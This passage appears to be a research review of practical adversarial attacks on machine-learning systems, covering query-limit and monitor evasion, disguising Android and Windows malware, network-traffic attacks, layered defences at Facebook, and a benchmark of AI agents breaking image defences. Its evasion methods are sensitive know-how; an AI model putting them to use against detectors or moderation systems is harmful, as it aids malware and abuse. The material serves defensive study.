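One reason is that about half the queries in a binary search fall on the flagged side of the boundary. An attacker can avoid this by starting from an image the system accepts and moving towards the forbidden one in small steps, stopping at the first flag. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, you have to try every floor from the bottom up, but with two you can use the first to test widely spaced floors and the second to check the floors in between.

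| Search to within a thousandth | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | about 5 |
| Large steps, then small ones | up to 63 | 2 |
| Small steps only | up to 1,000 | 1 |

With these numbers in the formula, the two-stage search gives a lower total than halving once a flag is weighted about 18 times as heavily as an ordinary query. Using small steps throughout gives the lowest total only if a flag is weighted more than about 940 times as heavily.

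Debenedetti and colleagues built these searches into existing attacks. On three test tasks, the cautious version of RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as the original, but sent 2 to 3.5 times as many queries in total. The trade-off was much worse for L2 attacks. Their most cautious version, based on HopSkipJump, reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplied unflagged ones by 350 to 1,400. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that such attacks can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, making the supposedly cheap unflagged queries the larger expense. Even at a tenth of a cent each, a million queries cost $1,000.

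They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original RayS needed 172 flagged queries to reach a median change of 32/255, four times the usual limit, and the cautious version needed 79. The changes were noticeable but left the content recognisable. Because the company sells its detector to people who expect to submit such images, it did not penalise flags. The test therefore measures how many flags an attacker would collect, but not how many a social network would tolerate. Collecting 79 flags for one picture is still a lot if the social network suspends accounts after a handful of violations.

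### Hidden outputs and similar queries

An operator can also make each query less informative. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom is a Meta employee, Facebook's spam defences begin with a layer that looks for automated activity and blocks rapid, repeated querying. Someone whose post disappears usually cannot tell which layer stopped it, and submitting the same post twice may produce different results. This is a serious problem for a decision-based attack, because if one answer in a binary search reflects something other than the content model, the search continues in the wrong half and finds a boundary that isn't there.

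Another defence looks for the nearly identical queries that an attack sends in succession. Eykholt and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with Blacklight, a detector that compares fingerprints of recent queries (the last 50 in their version) and raises an alarm when they match. Without the detector, Square Attack succeeded in all 100 trials against an adversarially trained network, after an average of 72 queries. With it, the attack succeeded before an alarm in only 13 trials.

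The figure of 72 is probably too low for an attacker who keeps to the usual budget. In a standard test with the same settings, Square Attack lowered the network's accuracy only from 82.60% to 81.32%, so it failed on nearly every image. The attack may have succeeded in every trial because its changes accumulated from one round to the next. The trials with and without the detector can still be compared, because both used the same procedure.

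An attacker who suspects such a detector is in use can send harmless pictures between the suspicious ones. The attack succeeded in 23 trials with 35 harmless pictures after each round, and in nearly all trials with more than 35. It took about 15 rounds on average, so sending 35 harmless pictures per round adds roughly 500 queries to the original 72. The attacker also has to guess how many queries the detector stores. Spreading the attack over several accounts can also evade the detector, unless the operator compares queries across all users, which requires more storage and could cause false alarms.

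None of this helps against an attacker who already has a good surrogate model, because the attacker can run the repeated queries on their own computer. Eykholt and colleagues also report high detection rates for PGD, but their trials assume that an attacker who has the model's parameters would still run the attack through the monitored service.

### What outsiders can reach

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out how often real systems give attackers the access that researchers assume. The survey ran from April to July 2023 and asked each person about one project. Only 4.1% reported that third parties had the access a white-box evasion attack requires, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion. Outsiders had no access to the data, the model or its outputs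 in 25.1% of cases. In 7.4%, they could submit inputs but not see outputs, which leaves an attacker with little choice but to try a transfer attack.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that eleven published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries | Practitioners whose system allows this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
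| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks need a number of queries that falls in the range of limits practitioners reported least often, apart from the very large limits. Making an attack more efficient may therefore not bring many more systems within reach. An attack that needs 1,000 queries fits the limits of about 24% of the systems, and one that needs 100 fits about 29%. Most of the systems in both groups have no limit. Attacks that need only a handful of queries, or none, would bring a larger gain.

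The percentages are rough because practitioners described their own systems, and more than three quarters of them worked for companies based in Europe or North America. The survey counted clients separately from third parties, although an attacker can often become a client by paying. It also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about products built on public language models. The results may also have become outdated since 2023.

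White-box access can be harder to obtain than it appears in a paper. Eykholt and colleagues examine a 2023 attack on a model that detects improper access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who requests one forbidden record and then makes other requests to disguise it. With the complete access log, the attack hid 77% of the forbidden requests and all of the disguising requests. With part of the log, it hid 70% and 25%. Even the partial log held about 24,700 requests a week, whereas a typical doctor sees about 140 patients a week. The attacker would also need a copy of the security model, which the hospital's IT staff control. A member of the IT staff might have both the log and the model, but could probably bypass the model without an adversarial example.

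### The 2021 phishing contest

In a 2021 contest, security companies gave entrants ten phishing pages and seven machine-learning detectors. Entrants had to change the pages' HTML so that every detector gave each page a phishing probability below 0.1, without changing how the pages looked in a browser. They could not see inside the detectors but could submit any page and read the probability. Each successful evasion earned a point. The number of queries broke ties, and a public leaderboard showed everyone's progress.

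The contest ran for 42 days, from 6 August to 17 September. Apruzzese and colleagues, using the organisers' records, report that four teams earned all 70 points.

| Place | Queries | First official submission | Last official submission | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | day 31 | day 42 | 2 |
| 2 | 343 | day 31 | day 41 | not stated |
| 3 | 608 | day 5 | day 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 9,982 | day 17 | day 42 | not stated |

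One round of testing all ten pages on all seven detectors takes 70 queries. The winners used fewer than five rounds' worth of queries, while the fourth-place team used 143 rounds' worth.

The third-place finisher was the first to evade every detector, on day 12, and the others then knew they needed fewer than 608 queries to win. The runners-up completed their attack on day 41 with 343 queries. Seven hours later, the winners, two researchers from Kaspersky, submitted nine pages that fooled every detector, and they finished the tenth the same day. They had considered training a surrogate but decided it would take too many queries, so they used their knowledge of HTML to disguise the pages by hand. The fourth-place team appears to have automated its attack, which probably required much less human work.

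The winning attack used 47% fewer queries than the third-place attack and 97% fewer than the fourth-place one, but it took far more time. Two people worked on it for 42 days, or 84 person-days, compared with 12 for the solo contestant. That is an extra quarter of a person-day for each of the 288 queries the winners saved.

That is an upper estimate, because nobody recorded working hours. The winners called their approach "wait-and-see", and may have done nothing for weeks. The rules also encouraged them to work longer in order to use fewer queries, which a criminal would do only if queries were risky or expensive. Even so, the contest shows that attackers can substitute human effort for queries, so a query count alone is a poor measure of what an attack requires.

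### What toolkits automate

An attacker rarely has to program a standard attack from scratch. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, 2018) offers attacks and defences through one interface that works with nine machine-learning libraries. The AdvSecureNet toolkit (Catal and Günther, *AdvSecureNet*, 2024) can run attacks from the command line, read its settings from a file and split the work across several graphics processors.

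In *LSTAR Framework*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, Tran (2024) measured how easily people could use such a tool. Twelve computer science students, some of whom had never heard of adversarial examples, explained their thinking aloud as they worked through four tasks, and all of them completed every task.

| Task | Average time (minutes) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Train and test a classifier for handwritten digits | 17 | 7–32 |
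| Attack it with the built-in FGSM | 7 | 4–21 |
| Train a new classifier on CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4–12 |
| Add an attack that the toolkit lacked | 38 | 22–78 |

In the last task, the students mainly struggled to get images into the format the graphics processor required. Several also had trouble choosing settings. The new attack was an iterative version of FGSM, and the toolkit already contained PGD, a nearly identical attack that they could copy from.

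Seven minutes is a fair estimate of how long a novice needs to run a ready-made attack, but only under very favourable conditions. The students attacked a model they had just trained themselves, so they did not have to find a way to query someone else's system or evade its monitoring. Nobody checked whether the altered images would be useful to an attacker.

Some of the remaining work is technical. Debenedetti and colleagues note that many published attacks need substantial changes before they work on a real system. To attack the commercial image detector, they had to change RayS because it relied on brightness differences much finer than the whole steps real systems accept. Tools designed for images also work poorly on other data. Silva (2025), in *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that most existing methods produced invalid records when applied to tables of network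 traffic, and that correcting the records lowered the success rate.

Old software also causes trouble. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 toolkits on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On 21 January 2026, only five had received any changes to their main code in the previous 180 days. The median toolkit went 41 months before its first 180-day gap without such changes. CleverHans, one of the best known, was inactive despite having more than 6,400 stars from GitHub users. An inactive toolkit may still work, particularly with older versions of other software, but the user may have to repair it first.

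### Computing time

Computing time hardly matters for many attackers, because someone who alters a file before sending it can let the computer run overnight. Time becomes a constraint when the input arrives during the attack, as with live video or speech.

In *ROOM*, Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues (2022) did part of the attack's computation before the target image arrived. Their method attacks a set of sample images and selects the change that most resembles all the others. When a new image arrives, PGD or Carlini and Wagner's attack starts from that change. The method made the classifier assign every MNIST digit to a chosen wrong class at 1,250 images per second. It succeeded on more than 60% of CIFAR-10 images at 200 per second and on 60% of ImageNet images at 16 per second.

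At 16 images per second, the attacker has about 63 milliseconds per image, roughly the duration of two frames of ordinary video. A faster processor would help, but these attacks also require the model's parameters and a way to insert the change into the live signal, both of which are likely to be harder to get than the processor.

### How far AI agents reduce the effort

AI agents, meaning language models that can run programs and revise their work based on the results, could take over much of the remaining effort. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can break defences against adversarial images. The agent receives a paper describing a defence and the code for that defence, and has to write a program that produces images the defended model misclassifies. Researchers have published whole papers on this task, and a computer can check the result.

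To collect real defences, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable ones with public code. They got the code from only 46 of these to run; the rest often failed because it depended on outdated software. The 46 papers supplied 51 defences. Another 24 came from a Google course, which had rewritten published defences as simply as possible for students.

An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of these and 54% of the course versions. Both sets contain the same general kind of defence, so the gap suggests that untidy research code was a large part of the difficulty. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its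 results.

These scores date from March 2025 and come from models that are several generations old, so current agents should do at least as well. The problems that held up Tran's students and the older agents, such as data formats and unfamiliar code, are ordinary programming problems, so agents that are better at programming should have less trouble with them.

The benchmark supplies the defence's code from the start, so it does not test whether an agent can gain access to a system. A cheap agent could do the kind of patient manual work that won the phishing contest, and do it on thousands of pages at once, but it would still have to submit those pages to somebody else's detector. As agents make this work cheaper, limits on access and the consequences of flagged queries account for more of the difficulty of an attack.

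### Repeated attempts

Cheap attempts matter because an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose the attacker who got past Blacklight in 13 of 100 trials loses an account with each alarm, and each new account gives another independent 13% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then $1-0.87^5$, or about 50%, with five accounts, and more than 95% with 22. On average the attacker would use about eight accounts for each success, so if an account costs $2, the defence adds around $15 to the price of an attack.

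The assumption of independence is often wrong. The 13% is an average over images, some of which are much easier to disguise than others. In the extreme case, 13 of every 100 images would always succeed and the rest never would. An attacker who wanted to publish one specific picture would then have a 13% chance however many accounts they used, while an attacker willing to publish any of 22 pictures would still have about a 95% chance. The formula is therefore more reliable for attackers who can vary the target or the content than for those who keep retrying the same input.

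The probability $p$ can also change between attempts. It rises if the attacker learns from each failure, and it may fall if the operator compares queries across accounts, because the first attempt can help the operator recognise the second.

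## Whether the altered input still works

An attack fails if the altered input no longer works. Spammers can add words one at a time without harming the message, but many models other than spam filters compute on numbers that an attacker cannot set individually. A change that fools such a model may not correspond to any file, transaction or network connection that could exist.

### Feature space and problem space

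A malware detector usually starts by extracting features from a program, such as whether it requests permission to send text messages or contains a particular web address. The model receives only these features, as a list of numbers. Researchers call the set of possible lists the feature space, and the set of real objects (programs, loan applications, network traffic) the problem space. A feature-space attack edits the list, while a problem-space attack edits the object and lets the system extract the features.

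Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write feature extraction as a function $\varphi$ that turns an object $z$ into a feature list $x$. An attacker who finds a change $\delta$ that fools the model still needs a real object with features $x+\delta$, which may not exist. This is rarely a problem with images, because an attacker can set each pixel independently and the altered pixel values already form an image. But a program's features depend on one another, and $\varphi$ discards most of the program, so an attacker can't reverse $\varphi$ to get a working file.

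### A network record that cannot exist

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, mention a simple dependency in data for detecting botnets, which are groups of infected computers under a criminal's control. One feature is the total number of bytes, $a$, another is the number of connections, $b$, and a third is the number of bytes per connection, $c$. In any real record, $a = b \times c$. Suppose a detector flags traffic when this score is above zero:

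$$0.2\,b + 0.01\,c - 0.0006\,a - 2$$

Suppose also that the tester allows each feature to change by up to 10%.

| Record | $b$ | $c$ | $a$ | $b \times c$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 |
| Unconstrained attack | 18 | 450 | 11,000 | 8,100 | −0.50 |
| After repair | 18 | 450 | 8,100 | 8,100 | 1.24 |
| Best valid record within 10% | 22 | 500 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 0.80 |
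| Valid record outside 10% | 31 | 500 | 15,500 | 15,500 | −0.10 |

The unconstrained attack follows the signs of the weights, lowering $b$ and $c$ and raising $a$. The altered values get past the detector, but no traffic could produce them, because 18 connections of 450 bytes add up to 8,100 bytes and the record lists 11,000. Correcting the total raises the score to 1.24, which is worse for the attacker than making no change.

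In real traffic, the attacker should make the opposite change and open more connections. Each extra connection adds 0.2 to the score but also brings 500 more bytes, which subtract 0.3, so the score falls by 0.1. An increase within the tester's 10% limit isn't enough, but traffic with 31 connections gets through, and an attacker who can open connections freely has no reason to stay within that limit. The unconstrained test missed this attack, and the success it counted was impossible in real traffic.

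Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, found the same problem in real data. One of their datasets consists of loan applications, in which the instalment $I$ depends on the loan amount $L$, the interest rate $R$ and the number of payments $T$:

$$I=\frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1}$$

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attacker lowers only the instalment, the input describes a loan that nobody could take out. Extending the loan to 60 months lowers the instalment to $222.44, but the longer term may also affect the model's output.

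Simonetto and colleagues attacked neural networks trained on the loans and botnet traffic. The table gives the percentage of records on which each attack fooled the model, and the percentage on which it did so with an altered record that satisfied every constraint.

| Attack | Loans: fooled | Loans: fooled and valid | Botnet: fooled | Botnet: fooled and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.20 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
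| PGD, then repair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C-PGD | 22.03 | 9.85 | 17.57 | 0 |
| MoEvA2 | 99.90 | 97.48 | 100 | 100 |

The repair used a mathematical solver to look for a valid record close to the one PGD had produced. It found one for every botnet record, but none of the repaired records fooled the model. C-PGD subtracts a penalty for broken constraints from the loss that PGD maximises. MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm that starts with copies of the valid original record, mutates and combines them, and keeps the versions that do best on the model's output, the size of the change and how well they meet the constraints.

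PGD's zeros are therefore evidence that the attack was unsuitable, not that the model was safe. The success rate also depended on the type of model. Against random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, MoEvA2's valid success rate was 41.51% on the loans and 5.41% on the botnet traffic.

These attacks still edit features directly and assume that the attacker knows the model. Even if the edited features satisfy every constraint that researchers have written down, a real object with those features may not exist, because the researchers may have missed some constraints.

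### Requirements for a real object

To rule out impossible objects altogether, Pierazzi and colleagues define the attack as a search over changes to the object itself. The attacker chooses a sequence of transformations $T$ to minimise

$$f\big(\varphi(T(z))\big),\qquad \varphi(T(z)) = x+\delta+\eta$$

where $f$ is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the class the attacker wants, so a negative value means success. The altered object $T(z)$ has to meet four requirements:

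- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make every change in the sequence. For example, an attacker may be able to add code to a program but not remove any safely.
- **Preserved semantics.** The object still does what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so this requirement is relative to a chosen set of tests.
- **Plausibility.** The object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
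- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change survives automatic steps that come before the model, such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs. A printed pattern has to survive lighting and distance as well.

The term $\eta$ stands for side-effect features, which change only because the object has to meet these requirements. For instance, adding a function call to a program may require adding code to prepare the call's inputs, and that code has features too. Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they may help or hinder the attacker.

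Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under constraints that cover everything the attacker could really do. The reverse holds if the attacker can also produce any permitted combination of feature values in a real object. Image attacks come close to meeting this condition, but attacks on software usually don't. A failed feature-space attack is therefore reassuring only if the test allowed all realistic changes and searched them thoroughly, and a successful one may be impossible to reproduce in a real object.

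### Disguising Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues then built such an attack against DREBIN, a detector of Android malware. DREBIN is a linear model whose features record whether an app contains particular components, such as permissions and web addresses. The attacker knows the whole model and proceeds as follows:

1. Take the 500 features that most strongly suggest a harmless app. For each, cut code with that feature out of up to five real apps, along with everything the code depends on.
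2. Put each piece into a minimal test app to measure its side effects, and discard any piece that makes an app look more malicious overall.
3. Sort the remaining pieces by how much they would lower the malicious app's score, and select pieces until the score crosses the threshold.
4. Insert all the selected pieces at once and check the real app's score.

The attack puts each inserted piece of code behind a condition that is always false, so the code never runs and the app's malicious behaviour stays the same. The condition is hard to evaluate without running the app, so a tool that removes unreachable code should not find the inserted code. To keep the app plausible, the attack uses code from real apps, limits the permissions it adds and adds none that Android lists as dangerous.

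Every app that the attack successfully built fooled DREBIN. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. The attack worked equally well against Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Before any attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of 5,952 malicious apps and Sec-SVM only 4,108, so the hardening made the detector miss more unmodified malware without stopping this attack. One inserted piece of code can change many features at once, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

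The perfect success rate leaves out apps on which the code-insertion tool crashed. To check that the altered apps still worked, Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started each one on an emulator. They describe this as a smoke test that does not explore every path through the app.

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests have led researchers to overestimate their attacks' success. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an app can open normally after its harmful part has stopped working. They also find that moving whole blocks of code between apps often prevents the altered app from building. In their example, adding a single web address this way brought in an entire class, an unwanted function call and a dummy version of Android's telephone manager. An attack called ADE avoided the extra code but broke the app by putting the address in a register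 that could not hold text.

Their own tool makes smaller changes and compares the original and altered apps' execution logs and calls to Android functions. It roughly halved the number of detections on VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many commercial antivirus products. They disagree with Pierazzi and colleagues partly about what to count. A success rate among finished apps measures how well the disguise works, but it leaves out the apps that fail to build, which an attacker has to discard. Comparing logs and calls is a much better test than opening the app, though it too covers only the behaviour that the test triggers.

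### Running altered Windows files

An attacker can put arbitrary bytes in some parts of a Windows program without touching its code. *MiniMal* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses four ways of doing this: filling unused bytes in the header, adding a section, filling gaps between sections and appending data to the end. The attacker, who sees only the detector's verdict, adds bytes from harmless programs until the file gets past the detector. The method then deletes as much as it can while the file still evades detection, first removing unnecessary changes and then trimming the rest. This reduced the average addition from 953 KB to 77 KB.

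With up to 500 queries per file, the attack succeeded against three machine-learning detectors on 99.96%, 98.56% and 99.62% of files. The additions averaged 32% to 39% of the original file's size, compared with 283% to 416% for three earlier methods. Small additions help an attacker because upload forms often limit file size and very large additions can stop a program from running.

Li and colleagues checked in two stages whether the altered programs still worked. During the attack, software verified the file's format and compared the original and altered programs' control-flow graphs, which map the possible routes through the code. After the attack, they ran 100 altered files in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records a program's behaviour, and compared the system functions each file called before and after the change. They base their claim of "100% functional integrity" on the close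 match they found for all 100 files.

Finding no failures among 100 files is good evidence, particularly since the changes leave the original code alone. But the test set contained 2,642 malicious files, and the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Some malware also stays inactive if it detects a sandbox. If both the original and the altered file stayed inactive, their behavior would match even if the altered file no longer worked.

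The success rates were much lower against antivirus products. On 200 files with up to 100 queries each, MiniMal evaded ClamAV 79% of the time and Avast 35%. UPX, an ordinary program for compressing Windows files, evaded them 37% and 29.5% of the time. Against Avast, that is 70 files for MiniMal and 59 for UPX, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and colleagues suspect that Avast also monitors what a program does in memory, which extra bytes in the file do not affect.

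### Altering network traffic

A network intrusion detector examines traffic for signs of an attack. To test altered traffic, researchers could replay it against a test machine and see whether the connection still works and the intrusion still succeeds. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), published attacks on these detectors generally lack such a check.

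Altering network traffic can fail in several ways. The receiving machine discards packets with faulty headers, and editing the contents of a packet can destroy the malicious command inside it. Some features, such as the number of bytes sent in reply, depend on the victim's computer. Others are linked, so the attacker cannot, for example, make a connection last longer while also shortening the gaps between packets in both directions.

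elShehaby and Matrawy organise these obstacles in an attack tree, a diagram that breaks the attacker's goal into steps, some of them alternatives and some necessary together. One main branch is to edit the features directly, which an outsider normally cannot do because the detector computes them internally. The other is to edit packets. This requires the attacker to keep both the connection and the intrusion working, deal with side effects, and know or guess which features the detector uses. Querying the detector is rarely possible either, since its alerts go to the network's own staff.

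They identify three routes that might work, each with a drawback:

- Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) had an infected machine pad its packets with 1 to 100 random bytes. This requires no knowledge of the detector, but the attacker gets no feedback, and the padding can make the traffic easier to detect.
- Ennaji and colleagues (2025) inferred the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times and processor use. These also vary with the load on the network.
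- Debicha and colleagues (2023) used a surrogate model, but assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data.

An attacker's knowledge of a model may go out of date. To test this, elShehaby and Matrawy trained three detectors on a public dataset of network traffic and retrained them daily on a mixture of old and new data, with no adversarial examples. They computed gradients from the first day's model and used them to attack that model and the two that followed. The table shows the share of malicious records that each detector missed under PGD. Without an attack, all three caught essentially every malicious record.

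| Detector | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 49.9% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Convolutional network | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Linear model | 100% | 0% | 0% |

elShehaby and Matrawy emphasise overall accuracy, which recovered to at least 93% after one day in the PGD tests. But they altered harmless records as well as malicious ones, and an intruder would have little reason to disguise harmless traffic. This matters most for the convolutional network. Its accuracy fell to 58.4% on the first day mainly because it flagged about three quarters of the harmless records, while it still caught 92% of the malicious ones.

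One round of retraining clearly weakened the old attack, but the experiment did not include an attacker who computes new gradients after each update, who might do as well as the original attack did before retraining. The experiment also altered features rather than packets, so it measured only how quickly knowledge of a model becomes outdated. Random padding uses no such knowledge, and elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to have little effect on it.

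### Changing words without changing the meaning

With text, any string of characters is a valid input, so the test is whether a reader would still understand it as the attacker intends. Software can't check this as directly as a sandbox can check whether a program runs. Pierazzi and colleagues, comparing attacks from different fields, list a text attack whose developers checked its plausibility with a user study. They also list an attack that disguises who wrote a piece of source code, and the researchers behind that one surveyed programmers.

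Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers also use automatic checks. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a proofreading program on the output of two attacks. DeepWordBug changes individual characters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". TextFooler replaces words with others of similar meaning, producing "faintly executed comedy". The program filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.31% of TextFooler's.

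This shows that a spelling checker would stop most of the first attack. It is weaker evidence that the second attack preserves meaning, because the proofreader does not flag "faintly executed", which a reader might find odd or less critical than the original. An attacker may also not need perfect prose, since a misspelling that would ruin a forged business letter could be acceptable in an abusive message.

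### Training against unrealistic attacks

Realistic attacks are slow to run as well as hard to build. In tests by Dyrmishi and colleagues, AIMED, which alters Windows malware and checks in a sandbox that it still works, took 45.3 seconds per example, while PGD took 0.002 seconds but produced only an unusable list of features. If training on such lists also protected a model against working malware, defenders could avoid most of that computing time.

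Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this idea on text, botnet traffic and Windows malware. For each task, they trained one model on unrealistic examples and another on the same number of realistic ones, then ran a realistic attack on both. The unrealistic examples came from DeepWordBug for text and from PGD for botnet traffic and malware. The realistic attacks were TextFooler for text, AIMED for malware and FENCE for botnet traffic. FENCE changes features but keeps the relationships between them valid. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, measured only on malicious examples for botnet traffic and malware.

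| Data | Realistic attack | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| News articles | TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| Botnet (Neris) | FENCE | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet (Rbot) | FENCE | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet (Virut) | FENCE | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
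| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

Training on unrealistic examples improved robustness as much as training on realistic ones for botnet detection, helped somewhat with text and did almost nothing for malware. Adding more of them didn't help. Text models trained on four times as many DeepWordBug examples were still less robust than those trained on TextFooler examples, and raising the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 had no visible effect. Feature lists from MoEvA2 satisfied all the written constraints for malware, but training on them slightly lowered robust accuracy, to 75.75%.

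To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the directions in which the attacks moved each example, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. PGD and FENCE scored 0.88 to 0.97 on the botnet data, and both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. On malware, PGD and AIMED scored only 0.39, and AIMED moved examples much further. Direction alone cannot explain the text results, because DeepWordBug and TextFooler scored 0.89 and 0.92, about the same as the botnet attacks, yet the protection was only partial. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to TextFooler's examples being more spread out, so that DeepWordBug's left some areas uncovered.

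The botnet result is the most encouraging, but its scores of 100 are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test included only botnet records and a model could get a perfect score by flagging everything. The accompanying measure of ordinary performance, the area under the ROC curve, describes how well a model ranks records and would not show a change in how many it flags. FENCE also relies on gradients, so testing with an attack that doesn't use them would help check that the training had not merely hidden the gradient.

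The malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradient for PGD to use. The PGD examples therefore came from a separate neural network and may not have matched the forest's weaknesses well. But MoEvA2 can attack a forest directly, and its examples didn't help either.

A small trial is probably the best guide for a defender. Generating 1,500 examples with AIMED takes about 19 hours on one machine at the reported speed, which is practical for a security company. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the malware detector only against AIMED, so a model trained on these examples may still be vulnerable to a different realistic attack. In their text experiments, though, training on TextFooler also raised accuracy on film reviews altered by PWWS, another attack that substitutes synonyms, from 12.22% to 27.51%.

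## When the model is one part of a larger pipeline

Other components in a system may stop a working adversarial example before it reaches the model, alter it on the way, or override the model's answer. They can also magnify the model's error if they rely on its output. At Facebook, the layers around the content classifier make fooling that classifier much less useful to a spammer. In Gmail, researchers found that an error in one small model could keep a malicious attachment from reaching the scanner designed to catch it.

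### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook's spam defences worked in 2022. Their example is a spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with a link. Research papers often treat this as a contest with a single classifier, which examines the post and immediately allows or blocks it. At Facebook, the content classifiers were in the last of four layers:

1. **Automation.** This layer detects scripts and bots, whether they are posting or only reading, and whether or not they have logged in.
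2. **Access.** Posting requires an account, so this layer checks for fake accounts, compromised accounts and stolen access tokens.
3. **Activity.** Spammers behave differently from ordinary users. This layer examines how an account interacts with other accounts, what mix of actions it takes and how quickly.
4. **Application.** Classifiers, including deep networks, check the content itself for nudity, hate speech and other prohibited material.

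Altering the image affects only the last layer, because it does not make a fake account look genuine or a script look like a person. Suppose 20% of a spammer's posts get through the first three layers and the classifier misses 10% of those, so 2% of the posts appear. An attack that fooled the classifier every time would raise this to 20%, a tenfold gain for the spammer, but the system would still block 80% of the posts. Apruzzese and colleagues give no such rates for Facebook, so the real gain could be larger or smaller.

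The layers also share information. If an account looks suspicious but not enough to block, the system may allow it fewer actions. A separate response layer then handles malicious posts. It can ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA (a test to tell people from programs) or wait. Because the system may be waiting, a spammer whose post stays up cannot be sure that the post fooled the classifier.

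Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if ordinary users may not know whether, when or why it reacted, or what changed. Query attacks on these systems are unreliable because the feedback is delayed or unclear.

These defences work best against large-scale abuse. The first three layers have little to detect when someone posts one forbidden picture by hand from a genuine account. Apruzzese and colleagues expect most violations that reach the last layer to be of this kind. The content classifier is almost the only barrier to these users, so a laboratory test of it better predicts what would happen on the site.

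### Weaknesses between components

Extra components can also create new weaknesses. Many image systems shrink a picture before classifying it. A simple way to shrink it to a quarter of its width and height is to keep one pixel in every sixteen. An attacker who alters only those pixels can make the small version show something different, while a person looking at the original mostly sees the unaltered pixels. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack by Xiao and colleagues that exploited preprocessing in this way. The model labelled the shrunken picture correctly, so a test of the model alone would find no error, but the label was wrong for the original picture.

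In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe attacks they developed with full access to deployed systems that had millions of users. They found that vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs, and that making each model more accurate did not fix these vulnerabilities. For example, if one model failed to reject an invalid input, later models had to process data they were not meant to handle.

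In the same tests, attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all the model's parameters. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. They do not name the products or count the attempts, so their findings are more useful as a list of things to check than as an estimate of how often systems fail.

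Even a simple component can help or hinder the same kind of attack. *SLIFER* (2024) tested a Windows malware detector that runs several kinds of analysis in sequence and stops at the first alarm. Some attacks that added content to a malicious file left recognisable byte patterns, and signatures (fixed rules for identifying known malware) blocked more of these attacks than analysis of the running program did. In other cases, the added content changed the file's size, so signatures that depended on size no longer matched.

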